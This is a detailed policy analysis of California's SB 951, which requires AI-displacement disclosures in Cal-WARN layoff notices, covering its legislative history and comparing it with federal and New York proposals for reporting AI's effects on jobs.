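California's SB 951 requires more detail than Connecticut's yes-or-no answer. When technology is a large enough cause of a mass layoff, the employer will have to report how many jobs it is cutting for that reason, which tasks the technology will take over and what kind of technology it is. Workers get the same notice, and the state must publish summaries. Senator Reyes, who introduced the bill, called it an "important first step", Giella reports. But employers decide for themselves whether technology was a large enough cause, and the law does not define the threshold.

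### Which events require a notice

Cal-WARN, which SB 951 amends, applies to each site separately. The enacted text, Chapter 860 of the state's 2026 statutes, keeps the old definition of a "covered establishment" as an industrial or commercial facility, or part of one, that employs at least 75 people or has done so within the past 12 months. A site that shrank from 80 people to 60 during that period is still covered.

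At such a site, three events require 60 days' written notice:

- **Mass layoff:** at least 50 employees lose their jobs within 30 days.
- **Relocation:** the employer moves all or nearly all of the site's operations 100 miles or more away.
- **Termination:** the employer ends all or nearly all of the operations at the site.

"Termination" here means closing a site, and the law does not cover individual dismissals. A reader could easily miss this, because the signing announcement, the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), and Giella's article both use the word without explaining it. However, closures and relocations have no minimum number of job losses, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). If the site that shrank to 60 people closes, the employer owes notice even if only 20 are left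 by then, provided that the site had 75 at some point in the previous 12 months.

Under Cal-WARN, only people who have worked for the employer for at least 6 of the past 12 months count as employees. If a company lays off 60 people and hired 15 of them in the past few months, only 45 count, and the company does not have to give notice of a mass layoff. Those 15 people still count towards the 75 needed for the law to cover the site, because that threshold refers to "persons".

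Cal-WARN defines a layoff as a separation "for lack of funds or lack of work". Replacing a worker with software would probably count, because SB 951 assumes that automation can cause a mass layoff. An employer might still argue that it involves neither, since the work still exists and the company can afford to pay for it.

Seasonal workers do not count if they knew when they were hired that the job was temporary. Employers in film, broadcasting, construction, logging and mining also do not have to give notice when they lay off people hired only for a project that has ended. For example, a film studio can lay off an animation crew hired for a single film without notice when the film is finished, even if it plans to use AI instead of a crew on the next one.

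Cal-WARN waives notice for a physical calamity or an act of war but, unlike the federal WARN Act, has no exception for unforeseeable business circumstances. A call-centre operator whose main client switches to an AI system without warning might be able to give shorter notice under the federal act, but would still have to give the full 60 days' notice in California.

The notice goes to the affected workers, the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), the top elected official in every city and county that loses jobs, and the local workforce development board. The board oversees job-search help and training in its area, so it has the most immediate use for details about which occupations are disappearing.

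### When technology is enough of a cause

The employer must add the AI disclosure if an AI system or other automated technology caused the layoff, relocation or closure "in whole or in substantial part" by "replacing or automating employment positions". The governor's announcement shortens this to events "caused by an AI system", omitting other automated technology and the word "substantial".

The law does not define "substantial part", and "substantial" has different meanings elsewhere in California law. In injury cases, the state's standard jury instructions describe a "substantial factor" as one that is more than remote or trivial. But for workers' compensation claims over psychiatric injuries from violence at work, the Labor Code defines a "substantial cause" as at least 35 to 40 percent of all the causes combined.

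The difference between the two definitions could decide many cases. Suppose a publisher lays off 60 copy editors after losing readers and buying editing software, and its managers think the software accounts for about a fifth of the decision. The publisher would have to disclose the software under the definition in the jury instructions, but not under the one in workers' compensation law. Neither definition governs layoff notices, though a court could borrow from either.

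Lawmakers rejected a stricter test. Earlier versions of the bill used the phrase "caused in whole" for some duties, according to the digests on CalMatters' bill-tracking site. That wording would have excused an employer that could point to any second cause. The change makes it hard to argue that "substantial part" means nearly all. An employer that wants to be safe can estimate how many of the jobs it would have kept without the technology, and disclose if it is more than a few.

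The words "replacing or automating employment positions" also narrow the duty. Unlike Connecticut's "related to", they exclude a company that cuts jobs to pay for AI elsewhere in the business, or that uses AI only to choose whom to lay off.

SB 951 is harder to apply to software that helps people do their jobs faster. A company with 200 programmers might find that 140 of them, using AI coding tools, can produce as much as all 200 did before. If it lays off the other 60, it could argue that it has not automated any position, since people still do every kind of work they did before. The better reading is that the tools have replaced the 60 positions, because the company no longer needs anyone to fill them. SB 951 also requires employers to list the job functions that technology will automate, which suggests that the technology need not take over a whole job for the law to apply. But the law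 does not directly address this case, which may be common.

SB 951 also leaves unclear whether the AI system has to belong to the employer. The call-centre operator does not use its client's AI system, but that system replaces the operator's staff. SB 951 refers to "an AI system" without specifying whose, but its definition of a halt in hiring mentions "the employer's use" of AI. Lawmakers used the narrower phrase in one place and not the other, which is a fairly good argument that the operator has to disclose its client's system.

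### What the employer has to add

Every Cal-WARN notice must include what the federal act requires and several items that California has added. Since 1 January 2026, SB 617 has required employers to say whether they will arrange job-search services for the workers, and to give contact details for the workforce board and information about the state's food assistance programme. Littler's *California Expands State WARN Act Obligations* notes that employers can therefore no longer just reuse the content of a federal notice.

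If technology was a substantial cause, SB 951 requires four more items:

- the number of layoffs substantially due to the technology, with the occupation or job classification and the work location;
- the functions those workers performed that the technology will automate;
- the specific category or type of AI system or other technology;
- the statement "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top.

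Suppose a travel company with 300 people in Sacramento lays off 65 booking agents because a chatbot will handle most bookings, and 25 marketing staff because sales are down. The notice would carry the statement at the top and report 65 booking agents in Sacramento. It might list their automated functions as answering questions, changing reservations and issuing refunds, and identify the technology as a customer-service chatbot. The marketing staff would appear only in the ordinary part of the notice. An official could then see that technology accounts for 65 of the 90 layoffs, and a laid-off agent would learn which parts of the job the company expects software to do.

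An employer has to give these details only if it first decides that technology was a substantial cause of the layoff as a whole. If the company had replaced 5 booking agents and cut 85 marketing staff, it could reasonably conclude that technology was not a substantial cause, and it would not have to give details about the 5. A total of the reported jobs would therefore leave out small groups of automated jobs within larger layoffs.

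An employer that thinks technology was not a substantial cause of the layoffs does not have to say so. It sends an ordinary notice, which is as hard to interpret as an unchecked box on New York's form.

SB 951 defines AI much as Connecticut does, as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The definition allows for different levels of autonomy, so a tool that only drafts replies for a person to approve can count. The law does not define "other automated technology", which presumably includes warehouse conveyor belts, self-service tills and payroll programs that follow fixed rules.

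As in Connecticut, the duty does not depend on whether the technology is AI. But in California the notice must give the specific category or type of technology, so readers should be able to tell whether it is a chatbot or a conveyor belt. The employer probably does not have to name the product or its maker. "Software" would be too vague, but "a chatbot that answers customers' billing questions" would probably be enough.

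The requirement to list functions that "will be automated" is in the future tense, which fits a notice sent 60 days before the jobs end. It also fits a company that cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work later. Read literally, it would not cover functions that a company automated in January before laying people off in June. A court is unlikely to accept that as a reason to omit them, because a company could then avoid part of the disclosure just by waiting.

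### What EDD has to publish and study

EDD must publish a summary of the technology notices on its website as part of its regular Cal-WARN reporting and post a statewide summary of "technology displacements" every quarter. Neither Connecticut's law nor New York's form comes with a similar duty to publish.

The law lets EDD decide much of what the summaries contain. It does not specify whether they must name employers, list the types of technology or break the figures down by region. It also does not define "technology displacement", so EDD could count notices, workers or both. Counting notices would be misleading, because the travel company's notice includes the technology statement even though 25 of the 90 layoffs had another cause. Counting the jobs that employers attribute to technology would be better, and every complete technology notice will include that number.

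The workload should be modest. EDD processed 622 notices covering 32,963 workers between 1 July and 30 November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *California Layoffs (WARN Notices)* (2026), which compiles them from the department's public report. That is about 370 notices a quarter, and only some will concern technology. The public report, which EDD updates twice a week, already lists each company's name, county, number of affected workers and type of event. Adding a column for technology would let researchers count the notices themselves instead of relying on the quarterly summary.

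EDD was less optimistic in the spring. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, EDD estimated that an earlier, broader version of the bill would cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run. The committee also reported EDD's warning that changes to its computer systems might prevent a start on 1 January 2027. The final law gives EDD less to do but appropriates no money for the work. The first summaries could therefore be late, especially since the law sets no deadline for them. Employers would still have to comply, because their duty does not depend on EDD being ready.

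EDD must also report to the legislature by 1 January 2028 on how AI affects hiring, including effects on industries and occupations statewide and in each region. This report is the only part of SB 951 that deals with what it calls a technological cessation in hiring. The term means permanently ending hiring or contracting for an occupation or position, in whole or in part because of the employer's use of AI or other automated technology. A law firm that keeps its 12 paralegals but decides never to hire another because software can do the extra work fits the definition, but does not have to notify anyone.

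The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored the bill, describes the report as a study of AI's impact on "hiring and the workforce". The legal minimum is lower than that suggests. The report has to contain at least one of these:

- recommendations on whether and how employers should give public notice when they stop hiring because of AI;
- a summary of hiring trends in industries or occupations with different levels of exposure to AI;
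- a summary of how businesses use AI and how it affects their hiring;
- a summary of existing research.

EDD could therefore meet most of its obligation by reviewing published studies. The recommendations would be more useful to lawmakers, because EDD would have to work out when such notices should be due, what they should contain and how to keep them accurate. The layoff notices will not help much with this, since a company that stops hiring does not necessarily lay anyone off. The section requiring the report expires on 1 January 2029, so EDD has to produce it only once.

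### What happens if a notice is incomplete

SB 951 adds no new penalties. Under Cal-WARN, employers that fail to give the required notice are already liable for up to 60 days of back pay and benefits for each affected worker, and for a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. Both penalties resemble the federal ones.

Back pay could far exceed the civil penalty. For 80 workers who each earn $1,200 a week, 60 days of back pay comes to a little over $800,000, while the civil penalty for 60 days would be at most $30,000. This difference matters because the law is unclear on whether leaving out the AI disclosure can lead to back pay.

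The penalty sections refer to the part of Cal-WARN that says who must receive notice and when. The AI disclosure requirement is in a later part, on what the notice must contain. An employer that notified everyone 60 days ahead but omitted the disclosure could argue that the penalties don't apply because it gave notice on time. The workers could reply that a notice without its required contents does not count as notice under the law. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Expands WARN Requirements* supports the workers' side. In discussing the items that SB 617 added, the law firm warns that a noncompliant notice can bring the existing penalties.

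Even if the workers won that argument, they might not receive much. Like the federal act, Cal-WARN subtracts wages paid during the violation from what the employer owes, so a company that kept everyone on full pay for the 60 days could argue that it had already paid most of it. A judge may also reduce the penalty if the employer investigated in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was following the law. Because "substantial part" is undefined, an employer that wrote down its reasons for a borderline decision would have a good chance of meeting that standard. An employer would have a much weaker case if it had told investors it was replacing its support staff with AI and then sent those workers an ordinary notice.

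Omissions are easier to catch in California because workers get the same notice as the state. A booking agent who spent the spring correcting a chatbot's answers will see if the notice doesn't mention the chatbot. Workers, unions and local governments can sue under Cal-WARN, and if they win, a court can order the employer to pay their legal fees. The Labor Commissioner, who enforces much of the state's employment law, can also inspect an employer's records in an investigation. None of this requires EDD to question the notices it receives, and SB 951 does not tell it to.

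### When the duty starts

The enacted text sets no start date, so SB 951 takes effect on California's default date, 1 January 2027. The default comes from Article IV, section 8(c) of the state constitution, which the California State Assembly's *2026 Legislative Calendar* (2026) cites. For most laws, that rule also requires 90 days to pass between enactment and 1 January. Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September, so the 90 days end on 29 December, three days before the law takes effect. The July date that Giella gives seems to belong to SB 947, the law on automated discipline and firing.

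SB 951 changes what a layoff notice must contain, but new California laws do not normally apply to actions taken before they take effect. An employer planning layoffs for 15 February 2027 must send notices by 17 December 2026, so it probably does not have to mention AI. For employers that give the minimum 60 days' notice, the new rule would first apply to layoffs on 2 March 2027. A company that does not want to disclose its use of AI as a reason could avoid the duty by sending its notices before 1 January 2027.

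The California Employment Development Department (EDD) does not seem to have published guidance on SB 951 by early December. It explained the previous year's changes in *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026), issued on 6 January, five days after those changes took effect. If EDD follows the same timetable, the first employers to file in 2027 will have to decide for themselves what "substantial part" means.

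## What California removed from the bill before passing it

The bill that Senator Reyes introduced on 2 February 2026 went much further than the law Newsom signed. It would have created a separate California Worker Technological Displacement Act that required 90 days' notice of AI layoffs and gave laid-off workers the right to bid for other jobs at the company. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI. Reyes gave up all of these provisions over the next seven months. The AI disclosure requirement stayed in the bill, and its test for whether AI caused a layoff ended up broader than the one the Senate approved in May.

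### What the original bill would have required

The first version, reproduced on CalMatters' bill-tracking site, had no minimum employer size. It covered public agencies as well as companies, and independent contractors as well as employees. It required notice when AI or other automation eliminated the jobs of 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less, within 12 months. A 12-person accounting firm, which is too small for Cal-WARN to cover, would have owed 90 days' notice to three bookkeepers it replaced with software. Cancelled contracts and large cuts in working hours could also have required notice.

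Employers would have had to name the AI system and the company that developed or sold it, and justify using it. Employers with more than 100 workers could not have discharged affected workers during the 90 days, and would have had to give them a "right of first bid" on other positions. The bill didn't explain how this right would work. A laid-off booking agent could presumably have applied for a sales job before outsiders did, but it was unclear whether the company would have had to hire her if she was qualified.

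An employer that gave no notice would have owed back pay and benefits, plus a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. Back pay would have been capped at 60 days, as under Cal-WARN, even though the required notice was 90 days.

Anyone could also have reported an employer to the Labor Commissioner, using evidence such as executives' public statements or filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The state could then have followed up when a company attributed layoffs to AI in statements to investors but not in its layoff notice. New York's form provides no way to resolve that kind of mismatch.

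### The case for the bill

The California Federation of Labor Unions argued that AI differs from earlier automation in its speed and reach, because employers can automate tasks in many industries at once. According to the Senate labor committee's April analysis, the federation pointed to Salesforce, which had laid off 4,000 customer-support staff and stopped hiring software engineers and lawyers. It also cited Anthropic's finding that 43% of the use of its Claude model was for automating tasks, and said OpenAI had found that AI could do many tasks in 44 occupations 100 times faster and cheaper than people.

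These figures are about tasks, and a company can automate many tasks without eliminating a job. The layoff examples depend on what companies chose to announce. But that weakness supports the federation's main request for reliable local data. The federation added that exaggerated claims about AI could still hurt workers, because employers might cut staff anyway and leave the remaining workers to do more.

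Reyes argued that AI could automate entire occupations "almost overnight". In a statement to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, she also cited research from the UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute, which found that Latino and Black workers were heavily employed in the jobs most susceptible to automation. Early notice would matter most to these workers if they have less savings to live on while they retrain. But the notices would not have included workers' race, so the bill's data could not have shown whether Latino and Black workers were losing more jobs.

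### How the layoff rules changed

The bill changed most between March and July. This table shows the main terms for layoffs:

| Version | Causal test | Layoffs that required notice | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | "in whole or in substantial part" | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less | 90 days |
| 26 March | "in whole or primarily" | Same as February | 90 days |
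| 14 May | "in whole" | 25 workers within 30 days | 60 days |
| 22 June | "in whole" | 50 workers within 30 days | 60 days |
| 2 July | "in whole or in substantial part" | Those that Cal-WARN already covered | 60 days |

In March, before the bill's first hearing, Reyes narrowed it so that it no longer covered cuts in hours, cancelled contracts or mere reductions in hiring. At the hearing on 8 April, a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the ban on discharging workers after they received notice had no exception for misconduct. An employee caught stealing a week after receiving notice could have kept the job for almost three more months. The bill was amended on 9 April to let employers discharge affected workers for "reasonable and substantiated cause". The amended version also extended the protection to workers at smaller employers, as Reyes had told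 committee staff she intended.

Reyes agreed on 14 May to the Chamber's request for the same 60-day notice period as Cal-WARN. She may also have been influenced by Governor Newsom's 2023 veto of a bill that would have lengthened Cal-WARN's period to 90 days. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations, she dropped the 25% threshold because it captured small businesses. The new version applied only if eliminating positions led to layoffs, which addressed the Chamber's complaint that a company could owe notice even if it moved everyone to other jobs.

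The Chamber had also warned that naming an AI system could reveal trade secrets and business strategy. The May version required only the "specific category or type" of system, but employers still had to name the vendor and justify using the technology. The Chamber called the May changes "modest improvements" but continued to object to the vendor and justification requirements and the threshold of 25 workers.

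On 22 June, Reyes raised the threshold to 50, limited the bill to employers with sites large enough to be covered by Cal-WARN, and removed the justification. She also removed outsiders' right to report employers, after the Chamber warned that any speculative news story about a company's technology could lead to a claim. The warning was probably overstated, because the bill had required evidence for such reports.

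This version also replaced the bill's own back-pay rules with a reference to Cal-WARN's enforcement sections. The reference omitted the section that provides for back pay, so it was unclear whether workers could still claim it. Burns (2026), in *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?*, assumed they could.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, complained that the bill still covered contractors and gave workers displaced by AI rights that other laid-off workers did not have. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was also concerned about two overlapping systems, and Reyes agreed to move the layoff rules into Cal-WARN. From 2 July, the layoff rules no longer covered contractors, and the bill no longer included the right to bid or the protection from discharge. The unions had wanted the right to bid as a way to reduce harm to current workers,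 and Reyes did not replace it.

### What each causal test would have covered

The causal test mattered as much as the size of the layoff. In the earlier example, a publisher lays off 60 copy editors after losing readers and buying editing software. Under "in whole or primarily", the publisher would have to give notice if the software was the main reason, but not if it accounted for only 20% of the decision. Under "in whole", the publisher would not have to give notice even if the software accounted for 90% of the decision, because the loss of readers also contributed. Under "in whole or in substantial part", the publisher would clearly have to give notice at 90%, but it is debatable whether 20% would be enough.

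Very few layoffs would have met the "in whole" test. The payments company Block came about as close as any employer when it cut roughly 40% of its staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said the business was strong and that AI tools had changed how the company could work. But he described those tools as "paired with smaller and flatter teams", so a lawyer could have argued that reorganisation was a second cause.

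The legislative analyses don't explain why Reyes adopted "in whole" in May, though the Chamber had complained in April about vague causation standards. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group then objected to the new wording, arguing that business decisions have several causes and that it would be nearly impossible to establish that AI was the only one. As evidence, it cited the absence of AI layoffs in New York's filings, although New York's form does not ask whether technology was the sole cause.

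The Assembly privacy committee agreed that layoffs were unlikely to have a single cause, and Reyes restored the wording "in whole or in substantial part". The association had opposed the bill, but its argument helped widen the duty. Employers could have avoided a duty limited to "in whole" much more easily, and the data would have been nearly useless.

### Objections that the amendments did not settle

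In August the Chamber's coalition argued that the words "category or type" were too vague. An employer that automates document drafting could accurately call the tool either generative AI or productivity software. A broad description might lead to an enforcement action, while naming the product might breach a confidentiality agreement with the vendor. Reyes removed the vendor's name on 21 August but did not define the categories. The coalition was right that employers might describe the same tool differently, which would make the data hard to compare. EDD could largely fix this by giving employers a standard list of technologies.

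The coalition also said that the bill duplicated the California AI-Unemployment Tracker, which EDD and the California Policy Lab, a University of California research institute, had launched that summer. The tracker uses unemployment claims, which record each person's occupation, industry and region, but these details don't show whether an employer replaced a particular worker with software. For example, the tracker can show that more bookkeepers are claiming benefits, while a layoff notice can show that one company's accounting system took over their work.

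On lawsuits, the coalition cited a study of California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), which lets workers sue for labour-law penalties on the state's behalf. Businesses paid about $824 million in settlements in 2022–23 in matters where PAGA claims and WARN notices overlapped. The overlap does not show that the notices caused the claims. When a company lays off hundreds of people, many of them may already have complaints about their pay, so it would probably face some of the same claims without a notice. However, the undefined phrase "substantial part" does give lawyers a new point to dispute.

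The Chamber also wanted lawmakers to wait for a state review of Cal-WARN, which it said SB 951 would pre-empt. On 21 May, Newsom had ordered the state's labour agency to recommend changes to the law by 17 November. Lawmakers passed the bill anyway, and Newsom signed it seven weeks before the recommendations were due.

### How the hiring notice became a study

The notice about hiring stayed in the bill longer than the right to bid. It would have required an employer to report a technological cessation in hiring to EDD, including the occupation, the work that AI would do, how many recently occupied positions the employer had decided not to fill, and whether the change had created other jobs. The law firm in the earlier example would have had to report its decision never to hire another paralegal, even though it laid nobody off.

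This would have closed part of what Burns calls the gap in Cal-WARN, which attrition and slower hiring may not trigger. But the duty would have been much harder to enforce. Unlike a layoff, a decision not to hire may have no date or written record, and the people who might have got the jobs can't complain because they don't know who they are.

Staff of the Assembly labour committee recommended in June that Reyes set a minimum number of positions, but she never did. The July version clarified that employers had to notify EDD even if existing workers kept their jobs, and the 13 August version limited the requirement to employers with at least 75 people at a site. A company with 80 employees at one site would still have had to notify EDD if it decided not to replace its only receptionist.

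Counties, cities and school groups objected to the bill, arguing that the right to bid conflicted with civil-service exams and seniority rules, and that they already had to negotiate with unions over some uses of technology. School districts also had their own layoff process, with notices due by 15 March and rehiring rights lasting 39 months.

In May, Reyes answered some of these objections by letting union contracts override the right to bid and exempting school districts that already sent layoff notices, though those districts would still have had to report to EDD once a year. The counties replied that courts would now have to decide when a contract conflicted with the bill. Moving the layoff rules into Cal-WARN in July resolved that dispute, but the bill still required public employers to report when they stopped hiring. On 20 August, RCRC's *Bill of the Week* (2026) repeated the rural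 county association's request to remove public agencies from the bill.

The hiring notice was also expensive. In May, EDD estimated that the bill would cost it $1.8 million, plus at least $400,000 a year. By August, it expected to spend only about $10,000 once and $100,000 a year, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis on CalMatters' site. The analysis does not explain the drop, but by then the bill would have had EDD receive the layoff details in notices it already processed.

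Enforcement had become the larger expense. The Labor Commissioner's office expected to spend $1.5 million in the first year and $1.4 million a year after that, mostly because of the hiring notice. It planned to pay AI experts to help investigate whether employers had stopped hiring without reporting it. The University of California also expected significant costs from a system to track decisions to stop hiring across its campuses.

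On 21 August Reyes replaced the hiring notice with the EDD study due by 1 January 2028. The floor analyses include no reason for the change, but the most likely explanations are the enforcement costs and the public employers' opposition. Five days later, the University of California and the main associations of the state's counties and cities were no longer listed as opponents, but the Chamber and most of its allies still were.

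Lawmakers broadened the study's definition of a technological cessation in hiring from one caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI to one caused "in whole or in part" by AI. The broader definition was easy to accept once employers no longer had to report anything. The study may recommend a hiring notice, but lawmakers would have to pass another bill to require one.

### The votes

The bill passed every committee, and no recorded vote was close. The Senate approved the May version, which still included the right to bid and the hiring notice, 28 to 9 on 20 May. The Assembly passed the final version 56 to 15 on 31 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the same day, 29 to 10 according to the bill's official history or 30 to 10 according to LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026).

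The cuts did little to win over opponents in the Senate, where the stronger version had already passed by about three to one. Reyes probably needed them more to reduce the cost and get Newsom's signature. Newsom had vetoed the 90-day notice bill in 2023 and a 2025 bill that would have restricted employers' use of automated decision systems.

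## Proposals for regular reports on AI and jobs

California dropped a proposed requirement that employers notify the state when they stop hiring because of AI. Two other bills, one in Congress and one in New York, would collect that information through regular reports instead of layoff notices. Employers would report AI's total effect on their jobs each quarter or year, including a layoff of three people or a job left empty after someone retired. The reports would come too late to help the affected workers, but they would give lawmakers broader statistics. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2026, while the federal bill has not left committee.

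### The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 5 November 2025. It would apply to federal agencies and publicly traded companies. The bill sets no minimum size for public companies, so a listed biotech firm with 30 employees would have to report just as Amazon would. A summary from the Office of Sen. Warner (2025) nonetheless refers to "major companies".

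The Labor Department would have 180 days to decide which private companies to include. It would have to choose categories with a significant workforce, value or effect on employment, and keep the requirements proportionate to a company's size. The bill's definitions seem to leave out companies that have no listed shares but file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, for example because they have sold bonds to the public. These companies appear to be neither "publicly-traded" nor "non-publicly-traded".

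Employers would have 30 days after each quarter to report four numbers for their US workforce:

- people they laid off because AI replaced or automated the functions those people performed;
- people they hired because they had adopted AI;
- positions that someone held during the previous quarter and that they decided not to fill because of AI;
- people they were retraining, or helping to retrain, because of AI.

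The causal test for all four is "substantially due", which is close to California's "substantial part". Neither phrase is defined. But the federal bill applies its test to individual workers and positions, while California's law first applies its test to the layoff as a whole. The travel company that could leave 5 booking agents whose jobs were automated out of its California notice would have to include them in the federal report if it were publicly traded.

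Unlike the WARN Act, the bill sets no minimum number of layoffs per site, so a public company that used AI to replace 40 people at each of 25 offices would report all 1,000.

The count of unfilled positions leaves out some jobs that companies choose not to fill. If a bank keeps its 12 paralegals but decides never to hire a thirteenth, it has nothing to report. If one of the 12 leaves and the bank decides to use software for her work, it reports one position. But if she leaves in January and the bank doesn't decide until August, it might not have to report the position, because nobody held it in the previous quarter.

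The bill uses the definition of AI from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The bill does not cover other technology, so a warehouse that replaces workers with ordinary conveyor belts would have nothing to report. Connecticut's question does cover that change.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Labor Department, would collect the answers. It could add the questions to an existing survey, either its own or the Census Bureau's, so that employers wouldn't have to fill out a separate form. It would publish a summary and the underlying data every quarter, and an analysis of AI's net effect on jobs every other quarter.

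The net figure could be misleading. An employer that wants to look good could use a looser standard for counting hires and retraining than for layoffs. Retraining a worker also doesn't create a job, so adding retrained workers to the hires would make AI's effect on jobs look better than it was.

The bill is unclear about whether figures for January layoffs would be due by 30 May or 29 August. The bureau would have 60 days after each quarter to publish its report, so the first quarter's report would be due by 30 May. But each report would summarise the disclosures that employers submit "during the quarter", and employers would not submit their January figures until April. Read literally, the bill would allow the bureau to leave those figures for the second quarter's report, due by 29 August.

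There is no penalty for failing to report or for reporting a false number, so in practice the reporting requirement might work much like a voluntary survey.

Representatives Steven Horsford of Nevada and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate, sponsored the House version. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was introduced on 18 June 2026, according to the official record. The text posted by Horsford's office matches the Senate bill on who reports, what they count, the causal test and publication. Like the Senate bill, it has no penalty.

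The sponsors have different worries. Hawley cited projections that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Horsford said too many companies were using AI "as cover to push workers out" (Office of Rep. Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). If he is right, some companies exaggerate AI's role in their layoffs. The bill would not stop them from doing the same in their reports to the Labor Department, which would have no specific duty to check.

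Neither version of the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act seems to have advanced since its introduction. Policy Soup, a bill-tracking site, lists the Senate bill as still before the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Giella, writing on 3 December 2026, describes no progress on either version. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

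### New York's AI Labor Information Act

New York's bill (S.8706-B in the Senate and A.9581-B in the Assembly) got much further. The Assembly passed it 105 to 35 and the Senate 38 to 22, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The Senate voted on 4 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026).

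State senator Michelle Hinchey, who sponsored the New York bill with Assemblymember Harry Bronson, first proposed a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI. She told the National Law Review that she removed the tax because she had no "clean enough answer" about where the money would go (*New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System*, 2026).

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), covers any business entity "doing business in the state" that employs more than 50 people or is publicly traded. Earlier versions, on the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8706B* (2026) page, set the threshold at more than 100 people, and the first version applied only to businesses "resident in the state".

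The 50 people do not have to work in New York, so a company with 60 employees in Ohio that does business in New York appears to be covered. The bill does not say whether such a company should report only its New York jobs. If national employers reported all their job losses, the state's totals would be far too high. The Department of Labor could prevent this with a clear instruction on the form.

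By 1 March each year, employers would have to estimate three numbers for the previous calendar year:

- employees "displaced, or whose hours have been reduced", because of AI;
- employees hired, or whose hours increased, because of AI;
- previously filled positions that the business decided not to fill because of AI.

Layoffs and small cuts in hours could count the same in the first number. A shop that lays off 10 cashiers and one that cuts 10 cashiers' shifts by two hours would both report 10. The bill does not define "artificial intelligence" or "displaced", which might include someone who moved to another job at the same company. The department would design the reporting form and could add requirements, so it could ask companies to report layoffs and shorter hours separately.

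New York's bill would also require employers to report their objectives in using AI, how often and for how long they use it, what human oversight it has, and how they protect any sensitive personal data. The federal bill would not require these details, but it would require information about retraining, which New York's bill would not.

The causal test, "due in full or in part", is looser than the federal one. The insurer in the earlier example laid off 40 clerks, 25 of whom would have lost their jobs even without the new software. Under this test, it could reasonably report either 15, the number of jobs it would otherwise have kept, or 40, because the software was part of the reason for the layoff. Two insurers in the same position could therefore honestly report very different numbers.

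A business that fails to report could owe up to $500 a day. If it fixes the problem within 90 days of being notified by the state, the labor commissioner would have to waive or reduce the penalty. *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*, by the law firm Thompson Coburn, calls this a "good faith" provision, but the bill's text does not require good faith. A business could deliberately wait for the state's letter, file within 90 days and pay little or nothing. The bill has no separate penalty for a false estimate.

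The department would publish totals by sector, location and business size within 120 days of the March deadline. A job that disappeared in January 2026 might not appear in the figures until late June 2027.

### Whether Governor Hochul will sign

Hochul had not acted on the bill by 4 September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026), a staff report on FingerLakes1.com. No report of a signature or veto seems to have appeared by early December, so the bill was probably still pending. She has until the end of the year to decide.

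Governor Hochul's record is mixed. She started New York's existing question about AI on the layoff form, so she has supported asking employers for this kind of information. But on 20 November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI services warn users about inaccurate answers. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) quotes her objection to the bill's "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". Part of her concern was free speech, which matters less for a report to a state agency. Her objection to uniform rules could apply here, since a restaurant group with 51 employees would have the same duties as a bank.

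Hochul could also sign the bill in return for changes. New York governors often do this through a chapter amendment, a deal in which lawmakers agree to amend a law the following year. She negotiated at least five of them for the 61 bills she acted on in November, according to Clark's *Full list* (2026). In December 2025, she signed a law on employees' repayment agreements, which a chapter amendment then delayed until February 2027, according to Reed Smith's *What's new in New York employment law* (2026).

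A delay would make sense for the AI reports too. The bill would take effect immediately, and the first reports would be due on 1 March 2027. If Hochul signed it in late December without changes, employers would have about two months to work out how AI had affected their workforce during all of 2026.

Cooney's separate bill to amend New York's WARN law has made less progress. The last action BillTrack50 lists is its referral to the Senate's labor committee on 16 January 2026. It will lapse at the end of the year, when the legislature's two-year session ends.

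### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The main objection is that employers cannot answer the questions reliably. The Business Council of New York State argues in its memo opposing the New York bill, *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, that companies cannot separate AI's effects from those of routine restructuring or market changes. It calls the required estimates "statistically speculative".

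David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of directly replacing them. He said the bill does not distinguish between the two, so the data would be inconsistent. But making workers more productive can also lead to job losses, as it did for the 60 programmers in the earlier example, and the "in part" test covers those losses. A total that includes them would still be useful for measuring job losses, though less useful for deciding which skills to teach.

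The insurer's choice between 15 and 40 is a more serious problem. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier warned that without a standard method, "the aggregated information may lead lawmakers to draw faulty conclusions". The department could provide one by telling employers to estimate how many of the lost jobs they would have kept without AI. The estimates would still be rough, but employers would all be measuring the same thing.

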